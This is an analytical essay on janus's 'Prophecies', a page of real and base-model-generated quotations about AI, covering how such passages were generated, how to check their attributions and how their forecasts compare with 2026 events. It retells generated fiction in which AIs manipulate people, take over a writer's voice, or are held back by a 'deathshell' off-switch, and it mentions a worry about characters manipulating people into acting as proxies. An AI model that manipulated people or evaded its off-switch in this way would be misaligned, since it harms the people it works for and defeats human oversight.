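# Prophecies: janus's collection of real and GPT-generated quotations about the coming of AI

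## What is Prophecies, and what did janus collect in it?

*Prophecies* is a long web page by the pseudonymous writer janus, on janus's site generative.ink. It collects passages about language, books and thinking machines, arranged by date from 8 A.D. to 2026, most with an author and title underneath. People wrote most of the early passages, and a language model wrote most of the late ones, which janus selected from a larger number of attempts. The page doesn't indicate which passages the model wrote.

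Prophecies opens with its only warning, "some quotes are apocryphal", and then arranges the quotations under year headings. Five headings cover everything before the twentieth century, while 2019 alone has five passages. The entries also get longer, from a few lines of verse at the start to single paragraphs of more than a thousand words near the end. When the words belong to a character in a novel or poem, janus usually credits the character first and puts the real author in brackets. The opening passage, from Ovid's poem on the Roman calendar, is therefore credited to "Janus (Ovid)", which is also a pun on janus's pseudonym. In it, the god of doorways and beginnings explains that people choose their words carefully on New Year's Day because omens attend beginnings.

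janus first appeared in 2020 on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models, according to the wiki entry *Janus*, a playful profile that also lists the handles repligate and moire. OpenAI released its model GPT-3 that same year. janus met it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on the model, later got direct access, and spent hundreds of hours with it. Essays and fiction came out of this, and so did the Loom, janus's tool for growing a tree of alternative texts and choosing among them. *Janus' GPT Wrangling* reproduces some of the fiction, a Harry Potter pastiche in which a wizard summons a walking corpse "through structures of words". The short post *Link to Language models are multiverse generators* recommends *Prophecies* alongside another piece of Harry Potter fiction and an essay on how to write instructions for GPT-3.

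GPT-3 was a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. It continues the text it is given instead of replying to it as an assistant would. A person supplies some text, called the prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word, a program draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The resulting text is called a completion, and running the same prompt again will normally produce a different one. A prompt can be very short. The prompt for *Language ex machina*, an essay that janus generated with a later OpenAI base model, was one heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and the symbol that opens a block quotation.

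Because the model continues documents, the prompt's appearance affects the output a good deal. GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when janus made the prompt resemble a programming tutorial with the sort command in it. Names also affect the output, and the quotations in Prophecies are signed. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus describes giving the base version of GPT-4 the text of comments from the forum LessWrong and measuring the probability it assigned to the true author's name. The probability was about 92 percent for the essayist Gwern Branwen and about 6 percent for the researcher Beth Barnes. Another commenter objected that Branwen was an easy case, with over 11,000 comments on the site for a model to learn from.

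### Books, language and machines that write

Many of the older quotations treat books as alive. In the best known, John Milton wrote in 1644 that "books are not absolutely dead things" and that they preserve the intellect that bred them as if in a vial. This reads like a remark about training data only because janus placed it above passages about machines that learn from libraries. Milton was attacking a law that made printers get a licence before they published. Just before the sentence janus uses, he grants that the state has good reason to watch books and punish the bad ones as it would punish criminals. He thinks books are dangerous because they are alive, and for the same reason he compares destroying a good book to killing a man.

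The English diarist W. N. P. Barbellion, quoted under 1919, describes a library porter who handles books all day without realising that each is "a Person and not a Thing". Benjamin Franklin's epitaph for himself compares his body to the cover of an old book and promises a "new & more perfect Edition", a printer's joke about the Christian resurrection. (janus lists it under 1782, but Franklin wrote it around 1728, in his early twenties.) In this collection, the epitaph can be read as a proposal for bringing people back as text, an idea that two later quotations take seriously. Branwen, under 2019, asks whether a person's surviving writings could be enough to recreate them, and recalls his horror when a small model trained on his chat logs imitated him. John David Pressman, a writer on AI whom janus quotes several times, predicts under 2022 that language models will let people talk with the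 dead of any period as the dead saw themselves.

In the 1836 entry, Wilhelm von Humboldt writes that language grows over millennia "into an independent force", and that its products carry with them the breath that produces more. He was introducing a study of Kawi, an old literary language of Java, and meant that each generation inherits a language that shapes its thought and reshapes that language in turn. He was not writing about machines. Still, the passage fits AI more closely than Milton's does, since a base model does extend language from the accumulated products of language. To make it fit, janus only had to leave out the Javanese context. In the 2018 entry, the philosopher Reza Negarestani makes the stronger claim that language is above all an engine for generating new cognitive abilities.

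Italo Calvino had actual writing machines in mind. In a 1967 lecture, he supposed that a computer could one day replace the author, and said that the reader would remain. In his account, the machine runs through all the permutations of its material, and occasionally one affects a human reader, who has an unconscious and a history. The machine cannot supply that effect itself. janus quotes both parts of this argument, which is fair to Calvino. The lecture also describes rather well how janus made *Prophecies*, with a machine producing variants and a person noticing when one works. Isaac Asimov's "Fault-Intolerant", from 1990, is a comic story about a word processor that learns its owner's style. janus quotes the moment when it writes his diary for him, better than he does.

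Stanislaw Lem's Golem XIV is a military supercomputer that loses interest in strategy and lectures to scientists instead. In the 1981 passage, it explains that it is "not an intelligent person but an Intelligence". It compares itself to water rather than to any particular river or sea, and says "I" only because human language gave it the pronoun. Lem was imagining a reasoner far above humanity, which GPT-3 was not. But he separates the capacity to think from any one person who thinks, and janus's later view of language models relies on a similar separation. Kim Stanley Robinson comes closer to the technology in his novel *Aurora* (2015). In it, a ship's computer told to write a narrative of the voyage concludes that its self is only the sentences of that narrative.

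A few entries are about many minds becoming one. In an entry dated 1955, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin describes the earth as enclosed in "a single thinking envelope". He expected human minds to converge in God. Meghan O'Gieblyn, writing in 2021, describes the temptation to hear GPT-3 as something like "All of humanity speaking in a single voice", and janus kept that qualification in the excerpt.

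### The forecasts

Some of the technical quotations are less prophetic than they look. Norbert Wiener's, from the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*, describes a computer that compiles statistics from its own experience and uses them to predict. Wiener's predictor estimated the next values of a signal from its past values; during the Second World War, he had worked on predicting the flight of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. The mathematics is related to next-word prediction, but he was not forecasting anything about language. Readers who know about language models will think of them anyway because the words "machine" and "prediction" appear close together.

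I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, forecast an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human being in every intellectual activity. He finished the first draft of his paper on it in 1963, the date janus gives, and published it in 1965. He expected the machine to need great skill with ordinary language, partly so that an instructor could teach it quickly and partly so that it could later teach the instructor. He thought it would translate and perhaps write "fine prose and poetry at high speed", and that it would probably depend on a very large artificial neural net.

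Good put language at the centre because he thought a machine, like a person, would need to reduce many different wordings to one clean content, which is easier to store and handle. He thought that grasping a sentence's meaning in this way was a general form of regeneration, his name for what a relay station on a telegraph line does when it receives a blurred pulse and sends on a clean one.

This is an impressive forecast for 1963, because Good was right about the kind of machine and the importance of language. janus's cutting makes it look a little more impressive. The ellipsis after the sentence about the neural net omits Good's suggestion that tiny radio transmitters and receivers might connect the parts of the net, which is not how anyone built one. Good was also wrong about the date, since he thought the machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

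George Dyson's 2012 entry, in the technical group, quotes what an engineer told him about the books that Google was then digitising: "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." Dyson was reporting a company's intentions, as he had already done in a 2005 essay, so he deserves credit more as a witness than as a prophet. The engineer doesn't explain in this remark how a machine would read the books or what it would gain from reading them.

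The remaining forecasts are about that. Alok Singh's "When To Stop", listed under 2016, is a set of offhand notes suggesting that people train on everything, clean the data less, put text and images into the same network, and make filling in missing words the default task. He adds, "If it picks up language, we could just try talking to it". If the date is right, he wrote this about two years before OpenAI's first GPT model, and it is the most accurate forecast on the page. It differs from GPT in one detail, which is that his network fills gaps inside a text, while GPT predicts what comes next. But the date is very uncertain. The only evidence for it in *Prophecies* is the heading, and an early heading does not guarantee that a passage is genuine, because janus also placed some generated passages among the earlier entries.

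Scott Alexander wrote in 2019, after the release of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. He compared learning to predict language with learning to play Go. Both sound like harmless, narrow tasks. But Go is about a board and language is about the world, so a system that keeps getting better at predicting text must keep picking up patterns in whatever the text describes. He called the task "a blank check". Leo Gao, a co-founder of EleutherAI, used the same contrast with Go in 2020 and drew a practical conclusion: if a language model contains a model of the world, it "may be possible" to build a first version of AGI around it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do intellectual work across the board, as people can.)

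Alexander and Gao were writing about technology that already existed, so their foresight was a different achievement from Good's. They were extending a trend and explaining why it might continue. Events have largely supported their argument. Companies did build their general-purpose systems on language models, but they added a great deal of further training because base models alone were hard to steer into dependable, useful work. The need for that training does little to weaken Alexander's claim, which was about what prediction can teach. Gao had written only of harnessing the model, so he did not claim that prediction would be enough.

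The genuine quotations from 2021 and 2022 include forum comments and social media posts, whose meaning can change when they lose their context. A LessWrong commenter called Aiyen, for example, writes, "By 2021, it was blatantly obvious" that AGI was coming. Aiyen was answering a hypothetical question about what the world would look like if AGI were very near, and wrote as if looking back. *Prophecies* gives the title of the discussion below the quotation, so readers see it only after reading what seems to be a historian's verdict.

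In his 2022 entry, Andrej Karpathy predicted that people would make custom textbooks for teaching language models. The next year, Microsoft researchers trained small models on machine-written textbooks. Erlja Jkdf worried on LessWrong that once everyone had a far stronger GPT, people would search it for the cleverest character it could support, and that this character would soon manipulate them into acting as its proxies. Nick Cammarata instead described his own conversations with a model, which he compared to a "genius friend" who is both a doctor and a lawyer.

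### How the page changed

As the years covered by the generated passages in *Prophecies* went by, janus added genuine quotations from those years. The collection therefore shifts gradually from real to generated text over several years. The 2020 and 2021 sections contain both kinds, and genuine material continues into 2023. A long 2023 entry by Pressman looks back on the launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and imagines a more advanced version of Anthropic's Claude reading what people write about it. Bing's chatbot appeared in February 2023 and Claude became available in March, so janus almost certainly added the entry that spring or later.

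It is unclear when janus first published Prophecies. If janus wrote entries for future years and added real ones later, some version must be older than the 2023 material. Janus probably began generating the quotations no earlier than 2020, when GPT-3 came out. In a LessWrong comment, janus links to the page as a "science fiction/takeoff story" ("takeoff" usually means a rapid rise in the abilities of AI) and claims to have "scryed" it, as one would with a crystal ball. The comment is undated, but it appears among others about the Bing chatbot, so it is probably from early 2023. Someone replied that they had read the page a few days before.

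For an experiment, *Claude's dark spiritual AI futurism* gave the model Claude Opus the quotations from Prophecies up to 2022 and asked it to continue from 2023. That cutoff is sensible, though the quotations it supplied include several generated passages.

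## How were the generated passages written and chosen?

janus started with a document of dated quotations, typed a new year at the bottom and let a base model continue. The document so far consisted of years, passages and signatures, so the likeliest continuation was another passage with a signature. janus ran the same prompt several times, read the completions and kept one. That passage joined the document, and the longer document became the next prompt.

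This account is a reconstruction, because *Prophecies* doesn't describe its method or name the model. The layout of the page supports it, and so does *Claude's dark spiritual AI futurism*, which describes an attempt to replicate what it calls the "prophecies prompt". The cycle was also janus's normal way of working with the Loom, according to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*. GPT-3 needed no extra training for this. The untuned model could pick up many text tasks from examples in the prompt, according to *GPT-3*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, and here the earlier quotations were the examples.

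The later entries show signs that janus fed chosen passages back into the model. A fictional AI called Mu first appears in a 2025 passage and returns in several 2026 passages with different narrators. The slogan "intellectual property is slavery" appears in a mock newspaper report and again in a later monologue. Independent completions would be very unlikely to share these details, so the earlier passages were almost certainly in the prompt when the model produced the later ones. A base model treats its own earlier output in the prompt the same way as a quotation from Milton, so one bad choice can make later passages worse. In the note to *Language ex machina*, janus gives this as a reason to select strictly, since senseless passages would harm the text generated after them.

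In each entry, the year comes before the passage and the signature comes after it. A base model writes from beginning to end, so the year could influence a new passage but the signature could not. Unless janus supplied a name by hand, the model wrote the passage first and then added a name that seemed to fit. The model therefore probably added the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's name to the 2025 passage because it suited the text, rather than writing the passage to imitate his style.

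### What a future date does

For an entry under 2026, the model assigns each possible passage a probability, P(text | earlier quotations, "2026"). This is the product of the probabilities of the passage's words, each given everything before it.

People wrote all of the model's training text before 2026. It therefore contained nothing that anyone had really written in that year, though it did contain text with 2026 on it, mostly fiction and forecasts. One can picture the model's distribution as a mixture of these kinds of text (the model doesn't carry out this sum explicitly):

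P(text | quotations, 2026) = P(fiction | quotations, 2026) × P(text | fiction, quotations, 2026) + P(forecast | quotations, 2026) × P(text | forecast, quotations, 2026) + smaller terms for everything else

The quotations change how likely each kind of text is to come next. A government budget projection might well mention 2026, but it would be strange after Lem, Gibson and a series of remarks about language models, while a narrative about machines that write would fit.

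The model estimates what a document like this would contain, not what will happen. Writers produce more stories about catastrophes than about uneventful years, so the model can be likely to generate a catastrophe that is unlikely to happen. Sampling does not distinguish good forecasts from good stories, though the model can extrapolate to some extent because its training text includes people's extrapolations and the list has a direction it can continue.

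The experiment with Claude Opus worked a little differently. An assistant can follow a direct request for more quotations, so the prompt didn't have to look like an unfinished document. The first date also had less effect, since 2023 was already over when Claude Opus came out.

### The Loom and its branches

The Loom keeps all the completions, including those the user doesn't choose. The introductory file in the *loom* code repository calls it an "experimental tree-based writing interface for GPT-3". The user writes a prompt and asks for any number of continuations, which the program stores as branches from the prompt. Each continuation can have its own branches. One view shows the whole tree, and another shows a single path through it, which reads like an ordinary document. A user who dislikes where a path has gone can return to an earlier point and start another branch.

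The user can also select a single word and step through alternatives to it, or rewrite a passage and save the new version beside the old one. There is also a "hidden memory", which the user can change from one point in the tree to the next. Someone who reads only the finished text can't be sure what else was in the model's prompt.

*Multiversal views on language models* (2021), which presents a writing interface of this kind, explains the idea behind the tree. Each time a program draws the next word, it passes over other words that would have led to different texts. A language model therefore defines a branching set of texts, which the paper calls a multiverse, and an ordinary completion is one path through it. The paper describes human imagination in the same way, since readers and writers also consider several ways a story might go.

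The paper describes adaptive branching, in which the program splits the text into alternative continuations where the model spreads its probability over many words. At these points, the alternatives are more likely to make sense and to take the text in different directions. Splitting after a fixed number of words would often put the branch in the wrong place. In the middle of a stock phrase, for example, the model may give one word nearly all the probability, and forcing it to use another would produce nonsense.

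Most programs built on GPT show only one branch at a time. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, another essay on Branwen's site, points out that showing more branches means paying to generate text that will probably go unread. It compares choosing a path to searching for one book in the Library of Babel, Borges's imaginary library of every possible book.

### How much choosing can add

Choosing one of N completions contributes at most log2 N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. For example, choosing one of four completions contributes at most 2 bits.

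In an invented example, someone generates 4 completions at each of 40 points and keeps one each time. Each choice contributes up to 2 bits, for a total of up to 80 bits. The finished text is one of 2^80 (about 10^24) possible paths, but the model writes only 160 completions because the person extends only the one they keep at each point.

Choosing at every step is far more efficient than waiting for the model to produce a whole good text by itself. Suppose that one completion in four is good enough to keep. A model running unaided would produce acceptable text at all 40 points in about one run out of 10^24. A person who stops at each point and generates completions until one is good enough would need an average of 160.

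If each completion in the example had 50 words, and each word settled 4 bits on average (also an invented figure), the whole text would contain about 8,000 bits, and the person's 80 bits of choices would be about one percent of it. Someone who writes almost none of the text can still determine its subject and argument by choosing among completions, because each choice changes the prompt for everything after it.

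log2 N is only an upper limit. If four completions are nearly identical, choosing among them adds very little. *Generative AI mode collapse*, also on Branwen's site, describes how models' outputs often become less diverse after they are trained as assistants, so curation can add more with a base model. The quality of the choices matters too, since someone who picked all 40 completions by rolling dice would also end up with one path among 10^24.

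### What janus has said about curation

janus's fullest statement about curation is the note to *Language ex machina*. It describes that essay, and janus may have worked differently on *Prophecies*. The model was code-davinci-002 and the tool was the Loom. janus made "occasional small interventions and edits" and otherwise chose among completions. The choices had a purpose: janus was looking for a way to certain concepts that janus already had in mind but had never seen in writing. Some of them later went into janus's essay *Simulators*.

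In a reply to a reader, janus said that the content was "very much due to me", and that most of the ideas were janus's own or too similar to be an accident, although janus had never told the model about them. The arithmetic makes this plausible, because a person can steer towards an idea just by recognising it. But recognition is weak evidence of where an idea came from, because anyone who keeps the completions that feel right will end up with a text full of ideas that feel familiar. The essay also influenced janus, who credits it with an idea that was new to janus at the time, an analogy between the random choice of a word and a quantum measurement, both of which add new detail.

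Some readers thought the passages had no meaning. One wrote that "Curated babble is still babble", and someone later added that pruning works only if the babble contains something worth keeping. janus answered that several people had called the essay one of the most profound things they had ever read, and doubted that nonsense could affect several intelligent people that way. The reply was that intelligent people have believed all sorts of crazy things. The sceptics have the better argument here, because a strong response to a text is poor evidence that it makes sense, particularly when, as janus says, readers have to approach it receptively to get anything out of it.

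The essay includes an account of how it was written, in which an "analyst" selects significant passages and feeds them back into the model. This is roughly what janus did, but the account is itself generated, and its description of the analyst heavily editing the text contradicts janus's note. Generated passages in *Prophecies* that seem to explain the page deserve the same caution. In the Dijkstra entry, for instance, a narrator says that the generated parts "aren't tagged because there would be too many tags".

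### Testing the names

Dijkstra died in 2002 and the anthropologist David Graeber in 2020, yet both appear in *Prophecies* under 2025. The title below a 2025 scene in an automated boardroom is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in 2000. The title below one of the 2023 passages is *Reality Hunger*, a real 2010 book by David Shields. It suits this collection because Shields assembled the book largely from other people's sentences.

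These cases are easy to identify by their dates. For passages dated before or during the crossover, a reader has to check the author's life, then the title, and then the words themselves. The entry for 2020 includes remarks about Kafka and automata attributed to the novelist Anthony Burgess, who died in 1993. The date is suspicious, but publishers do release work by dead authors, and janus sometimes misdates genuine quotations too. The reader then has to check whether Burgess ever wrote anything called "The Masks of the Prophet" and, if he did, whether the passage is in it.

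Anne Fadiman's *Ex Libris*, listed under 2021, is a real collection of essays about reading, published in 1998. The passage attributed to it describes a world in which "the text trumped flesh and the paper city reigned supreme". That seems unlike a personal essay about books, but searching a copy of the book would show whether the passage is genuine.

A title may also belong to someone else's work. Jo Walton's name appears under 2024 with "Don't bite the sun", the title of a 1976 novel by Tanith Lee. This mismatch doesn't prove that the passage was generated, since Walton often writes about older science fiction and could have used Lee's title for an essay. Base models do often combine real names and titles in this way, though. For example, *Language ex machina* attributes a quotation to Appendix F of Richard Feynman's memoir *Surely You're Joking*, but his famous Appendix F is in the official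 report on the Challenger disaster.

When searching for a phrase, it helps to look for a copy older than *Prophecies*, because copies of the page will match too. A failed search is stronger evidence that a passage was generated if the supposed source is a published book than if it is a forum comment, which someone may have deleted. Checking the name alone is not enough, because Branwen's 2019 entry is genuine but the 2025 and 2026 entries with Branwen's name are not.

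A base model can provide a rougher test. It will usually give very high probabilities to the next words of a famous passage, such as Milton's, because its training text contained so many copies. Invented quotations and obscure genuine passages don't have that many copies, so the test may not distinguish between them. A model trained after janus published the page may also have learned the invented quotations.

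### For and against false attribution

Poets were misdating prophecies long before language models existed. In Vergil's *Aeneid*, the ghost of the hero's father, speaking in the underworld, foretells the history of Rome up to the emperor Augustus, nearly all of which had already happened for Vergil's audience. Michalowicz (2023) suggests that they must have felt "temporal vertigo" at hearing their past as a future still to come. *Prophecies* does the reverse, giving later dates to existing passages, and the effect is similar. But Vergil's audience knew their own history and knew that the ghost was a character in a poem, while a reader who comes across Burgess on Kafka has no such knowledge to rely on.

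The best argument for leaving the passages unmarked is that labels would change how people read them. In the note to *Language ex machina*, janus argues that readers who know a text is generated keep wondering whether it makes sense. Uncertainty also suits a collection about machines that learn to imitate human writing. One reader of *Language ex machina* particularly enjoyed piecing together the clues and admired how hard it became to tell which parts were human.

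Another reader, by contrast, noticed a fake Feynman quotation and fake links and saw no reason to believe anything else in the essay, including a claim that the ancient Greeks trained a goose to peck at numbers. The reader complained that such falsehoods were now "poisoning the web". The objection applies more strongly to *Prophecies*, which attributes invented statements about AI to living people who work on the subject, such as Luke Muehlhauser. Copying one of these quotations separates it from the opening warning. A passage dated 2026 was obviously invented when 2026 was years away, but readers can no longer tell from the date.

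janus found a better arrangement for *Language ex machina*, where the explanation sits at the top as a spoiler that readers can open before or after the essay. The Loom's online documentation, *loom*, introduces the tool with generated lines and links to a recording of the session they came from. A hidden list of the generated entries in *Prophecies* would let people read the page unprepared and still find out afterwards what Dijkstra never wrote.

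## What do the generated passages say, and how do they compare with what happened?

Most of the generated passages in *Prophecies* are about writing. Their narrators keep diaries, come across strange web pages or find a machine finishing their sentences, and they encounter the future through text far more often than through robots or weapons. The passages discussed here have future dates or other strong signs that a model wrote them.

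### Borrowed voices and written worlds

In "Week 4 of Auto Fiction", listed under 2024, a writer has paid for a program that writes in his place. Hoping to reassure himself that he has talent, he opens a tab of recent work and finds mostly pastiche, including a TED talk on the spiritual value of the video game *Animal Crossing*. A few pieces are beautiful, and they all have his name on them. He decides they must be the work of someone special, then realises this person is "a fiction of me". The idea resembles Asimov's story about the diary-writing word processor.

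"Final Blog Entry?", the 2025 passage attributed to Dijkstra, is a darker version. The narrator asks an AI whether he should be afraid of it. It says yes, and that he should fear "the end". It sends him to a blog about an Elon Musk interview from slightly in the future, and he then realises that the AI is generating his own blog entry in his voice. When he asks whether it will kill him, it tells him not to worry, because "everyone becomes me".

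"Multireal", also listed under 2025, is about bringing back the dead. Its narrator reports that people have moved from imitating life to reproducing it, and that a "ghost parliament" of dead statesmen, soldiers and gladiators now has a working legal system, as far as the sensors can detect. That qualification is apt, since the sensors can only measure how the ghosts behave. Branwen's genuine 2019 entry is also about recreating people from their records.

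In "Pronoia Monolith", under 2023, a factory worker spends a month's wages a day on a "dream-box" whose creatures know that they exist only in dreams and speak directly to the person watching. Soon he can think only in the box's feverish prose, and he starts writing himself as a character so that he can address whoever is watching him. A passage credited to David Shields applies the same idea to whole societies. Its narrator has simulated people simulate three thousand nineteenth-century novels, and finds that societies left running too long go mad and believe they are characters in a novel. (The next section explains why a base model might produce characters who notice such things.)

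Several of the 2026 passages treat reality as a text. In "Apocalypse Passport", the big technology companies vanish and their web addresses lead to pages reading "Hold Still". People who obey feel a neural network forming in their skulls, through which a superhuman AI writes her autobiography. In "The Dreaming", the last entry on the page, physics has become a narrative, and the AI's dreams about life after the apocalypse become events in the world.

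Few of the narrators in the generated passages seem to mind the catastrophes they describe. One says that AIs may kill everyone after all and finds the thought "a little banal now". In another passage, an AI persuades people to enter the Singularity by sympathising with how tired they are.

### The story of Mu

The longest story runs through several entries for 2025 and 2026. It is set at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a real nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In the story, three researchers huddle around an augmented-reality table, with twelve nanotechnology "shells" in the next room and a fourth researcher chained to one of them. Their AI, Mu, is a "multiverse optimizer". When they have a problem, someone asks Mu, and it searches other possible universes for a solution. Its objective is to maximise the chance that humanity survives.

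The shell with the chained researcher is the "deathshell", which is meant to keep Mu from murdering humanity. It goes off if Mu formulates a statement that raises the probability of certain events above a tiny threshold, ε. Mu is not allowed to think about the trigger. Its creator, "EY" (Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder), sees that this is difficult because telling someone not to think about elephants makes them think about elephants. His solution is to base the trigger on the hypothesis that the universe is a simulation that its god will probably terminate, and to have the trigger express this hypothesis without stating it.

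The problem is real, because anyone who builds an off-switch for a clever system has to consider what the system will do once it knows about the switch. The passage's solution has the vocabulary and confident pace of a technical explanation, but nobody could build anything from it. The passage never explains how a device would detect a forbidden thought, or how it could express a hypothesis without stating it.

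By June 2026, Mu is writing poetry. A visitor or colleague (the passage is unclear) admires one of the poems, considers destroying Mu before it gets any smarter, and postpones the decision for a month. In July, Mu is publishing short fairy tales that have become the basis of academic philosophy, though it writes most of its work for future AIs. It improves itself by repeatedly asking "I wonder if that is wrong?" and by rerunning abandoned lines of thought to look for weaknesses. Then it gets stuck on a problem it calls "Mu's bottleneck on Mu" and decides to put copies of itself inside other copies.

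In the final scene, the narrator believes that Mu is the hidden structure of time and that he may be Mu himself. He tells a fictional Gwern Branwen that he has been using nanobots to control what Branwen writes. Branwen replies that the nanobots malfunctioned and that he had them removed. The narrator then asks him to find a flaw in the Mu theory.

Branwen raises two objections to the narrator's theory about Mu. He says that science judges theories by what they predict, and that this one is "unfalsifiable; I cannot test it". The theory also holds that Mu keeps rewriting history, which would destroy the historical evidence the narrator uses to support it. Both objections are sound, and they are stated more clearly than anything else in the Mu story. The passage soon becomes less clear, when Branwen hands over a sheet of paper with a message about escaping from a waste-disposal site for dangerous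 information and, on the back, a list of ways in which everything is secretly Mu.

### Checking the dates

The fictional Branwen's objection suggests counting a generated claim in *Prophecies* as a forecast if it has a date, is specific enough for two strangers to agree on whether it came true, and could still have failed when the model produced it. This rule is meant to keep readers from mistaking the page for prophecy. janus called the page a science fiction story, and the generated essay *Language ex machina* includes a disclaimer that it makes no "exact predictions".

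Much of the page can't be scored because people wouldn't agree on whether its claims had come true, such as the claim that physics had become a narrative. Other passages describe things that already existed. One listed under 2023 describes AIs making fake videos of people saying things they never said, which is accurate, but people had been sharing deepfakes since 2017. "GPT-4 as Sublimit" is a slightly better prediction, since it also appears under 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. But the name was predictable after GPT-3, and the year was one of only a few plausible guesses.

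The most precise forecast, in "Apocalypse Passport", is that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM disappear on 13 August 2026, but none of them did. The Random Archivist's *2027* quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin talking about the company's newest model on 14 October, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, held an earnings call two weeks later. Another passage, whose text gives the date as 8 December 2025, wrongly claims that hardly anyone still understands the point of an essay.

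In the 2025 passage about the deathshell, MIRI had chosen "to focus more exclusively on math, formalization and algorithms", and the choice was paying off. In its January 2024 strategy update, the real MIRI (2024) announced instead that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and said it had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed in time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the institute's "new top priority". Late that year, a member of MIRI's communications team told Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that the institute still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

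The mistake reflects MIRI's earlier work. From 2013 the institute mainly studied the mathematical foundations of intelligent agents, so a model trained on writing about it would continue in that direction. The model could not have predicted that MIRI would change its mind, and the change went beyond switching to a different kind of research. By May 2024, when the fictional MIRI was running a superintelligence in its office, the real one described its objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024).

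The same passage contains a correct figure. It says that Yudkowsky turned to building Mu about twenty-five years after he started MIRI, which he co-founded in 2000. This is impressive arithmetic for a base model, if it wasn't luck, but the founding date was public and the heading gave the later year.

### How a loose reading makes a hit

The "Musk Consensus" is a mock *New York Times* report, dated 1 August 2026, about an agreement that does not exist. Eight weeks after that date, President Trump and the heads of six AI and technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, the Associated Press reported. A reader looking for successful predictions could count the passage as one.

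| | The "Musk Consensus" | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 August 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| Participants | Elon Musk, AI leaders and Chinese officials | Donald Trump and six US companies, including Musk's xAI |
| Terms | An end to making AI weapons; free source code for AI agents | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Origin | A joke that Musk posted while short of sleep | The White House |
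| Proposed overseers | MIRI and Musk's company Neuralink | A person whom Trump would name |

The generated report and the accord are the same event if both are described as "AI leaders and a government agree on voluntary principles in the summer or autumn of 2026", but that description leaves out everything in the report that could have been wrong. Musk's presence adds little to the match, since he was already one of the most famous people in the field when the model wrote the passage. The report's central demand, that companies give away their source code, has no counterpart in the accord.

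There are also many chances to find a match. A hypothetical reader who compares 50 generated claims with 200 news events has 10,000 pairs. If one pair in a thousand looks similar by accident, the reader will find about ten matches. The reader will probably remember those ten and forget the other 9,990, so it helps to settle the scoring rule before looking at the news.

### The forecast that is still open

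In "Talking To Eliza", listed under 2024, a person asks an AI how long it will be before AIs can teach themselves to improve themselves "much faster". The AI answers that current trends give a median of 2.7 years. The collection dates the conversation only by year, so the median falls between September 2026 and September 2027.

A median puts half the probability after the date, so a late arrival wouldn't refute it. With medians for a hundred events, we could check whether about half came early, but there is only one here. "Much faster" is also vague. The claim is still worth comparing with the evidence, because it is the only generated forecast on the page that looks better now than it would have a few years ago.

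The strongest evidence in its favour comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, a news report from 5 November 2026, gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused it. If the 80 percent refers to the added speed, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

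These numbers are uncertain. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public. He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, which is a fair question about the dialogue, where AIs teach themselves. At Anthropic, by contrast, people use AIs to help build the next one, and METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

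OpenAI's figures are similar in this respect. *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and that the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI describes people as "still central" to the work.

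A Russian news report on the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that, according to OpenAI's staff, the main ideas behind the company's recent models still came mostly from people. It also reports that on OpenAI's internal version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, the best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17 percent faster, far less than a doubling, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods.

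On 17 November 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, it also classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, one level below "Critical". Astra was the first model with that rating that OpenAI released to outside users. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi found the rating unsurprising and credited OpenAI for admitting it.

Whether the forecast came true depends on how we read the dialogue. It came true a little early if AI nearly doubling the pace of progress at one company is enough, but it hasn't come true yet if AIs have to improve themselves without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says "We are not there yet" about an AI that designs its own successor, and the November measurements don't contradict this. The second reading fits the dialogue better, since its AI expects to leave human understanding behind.

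A possibility between these two is that AI speeds up research for a while, then stops doing so as the remaining problems get harder. Research would keep accelerating only if each improvement added enough research capacity to outweigh the extra difficulty of the next. A speed-up over one year can't show whether this feedback could sustain itself, a question Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed in a July 2026 note for METR.

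### What the prompt had already supplied

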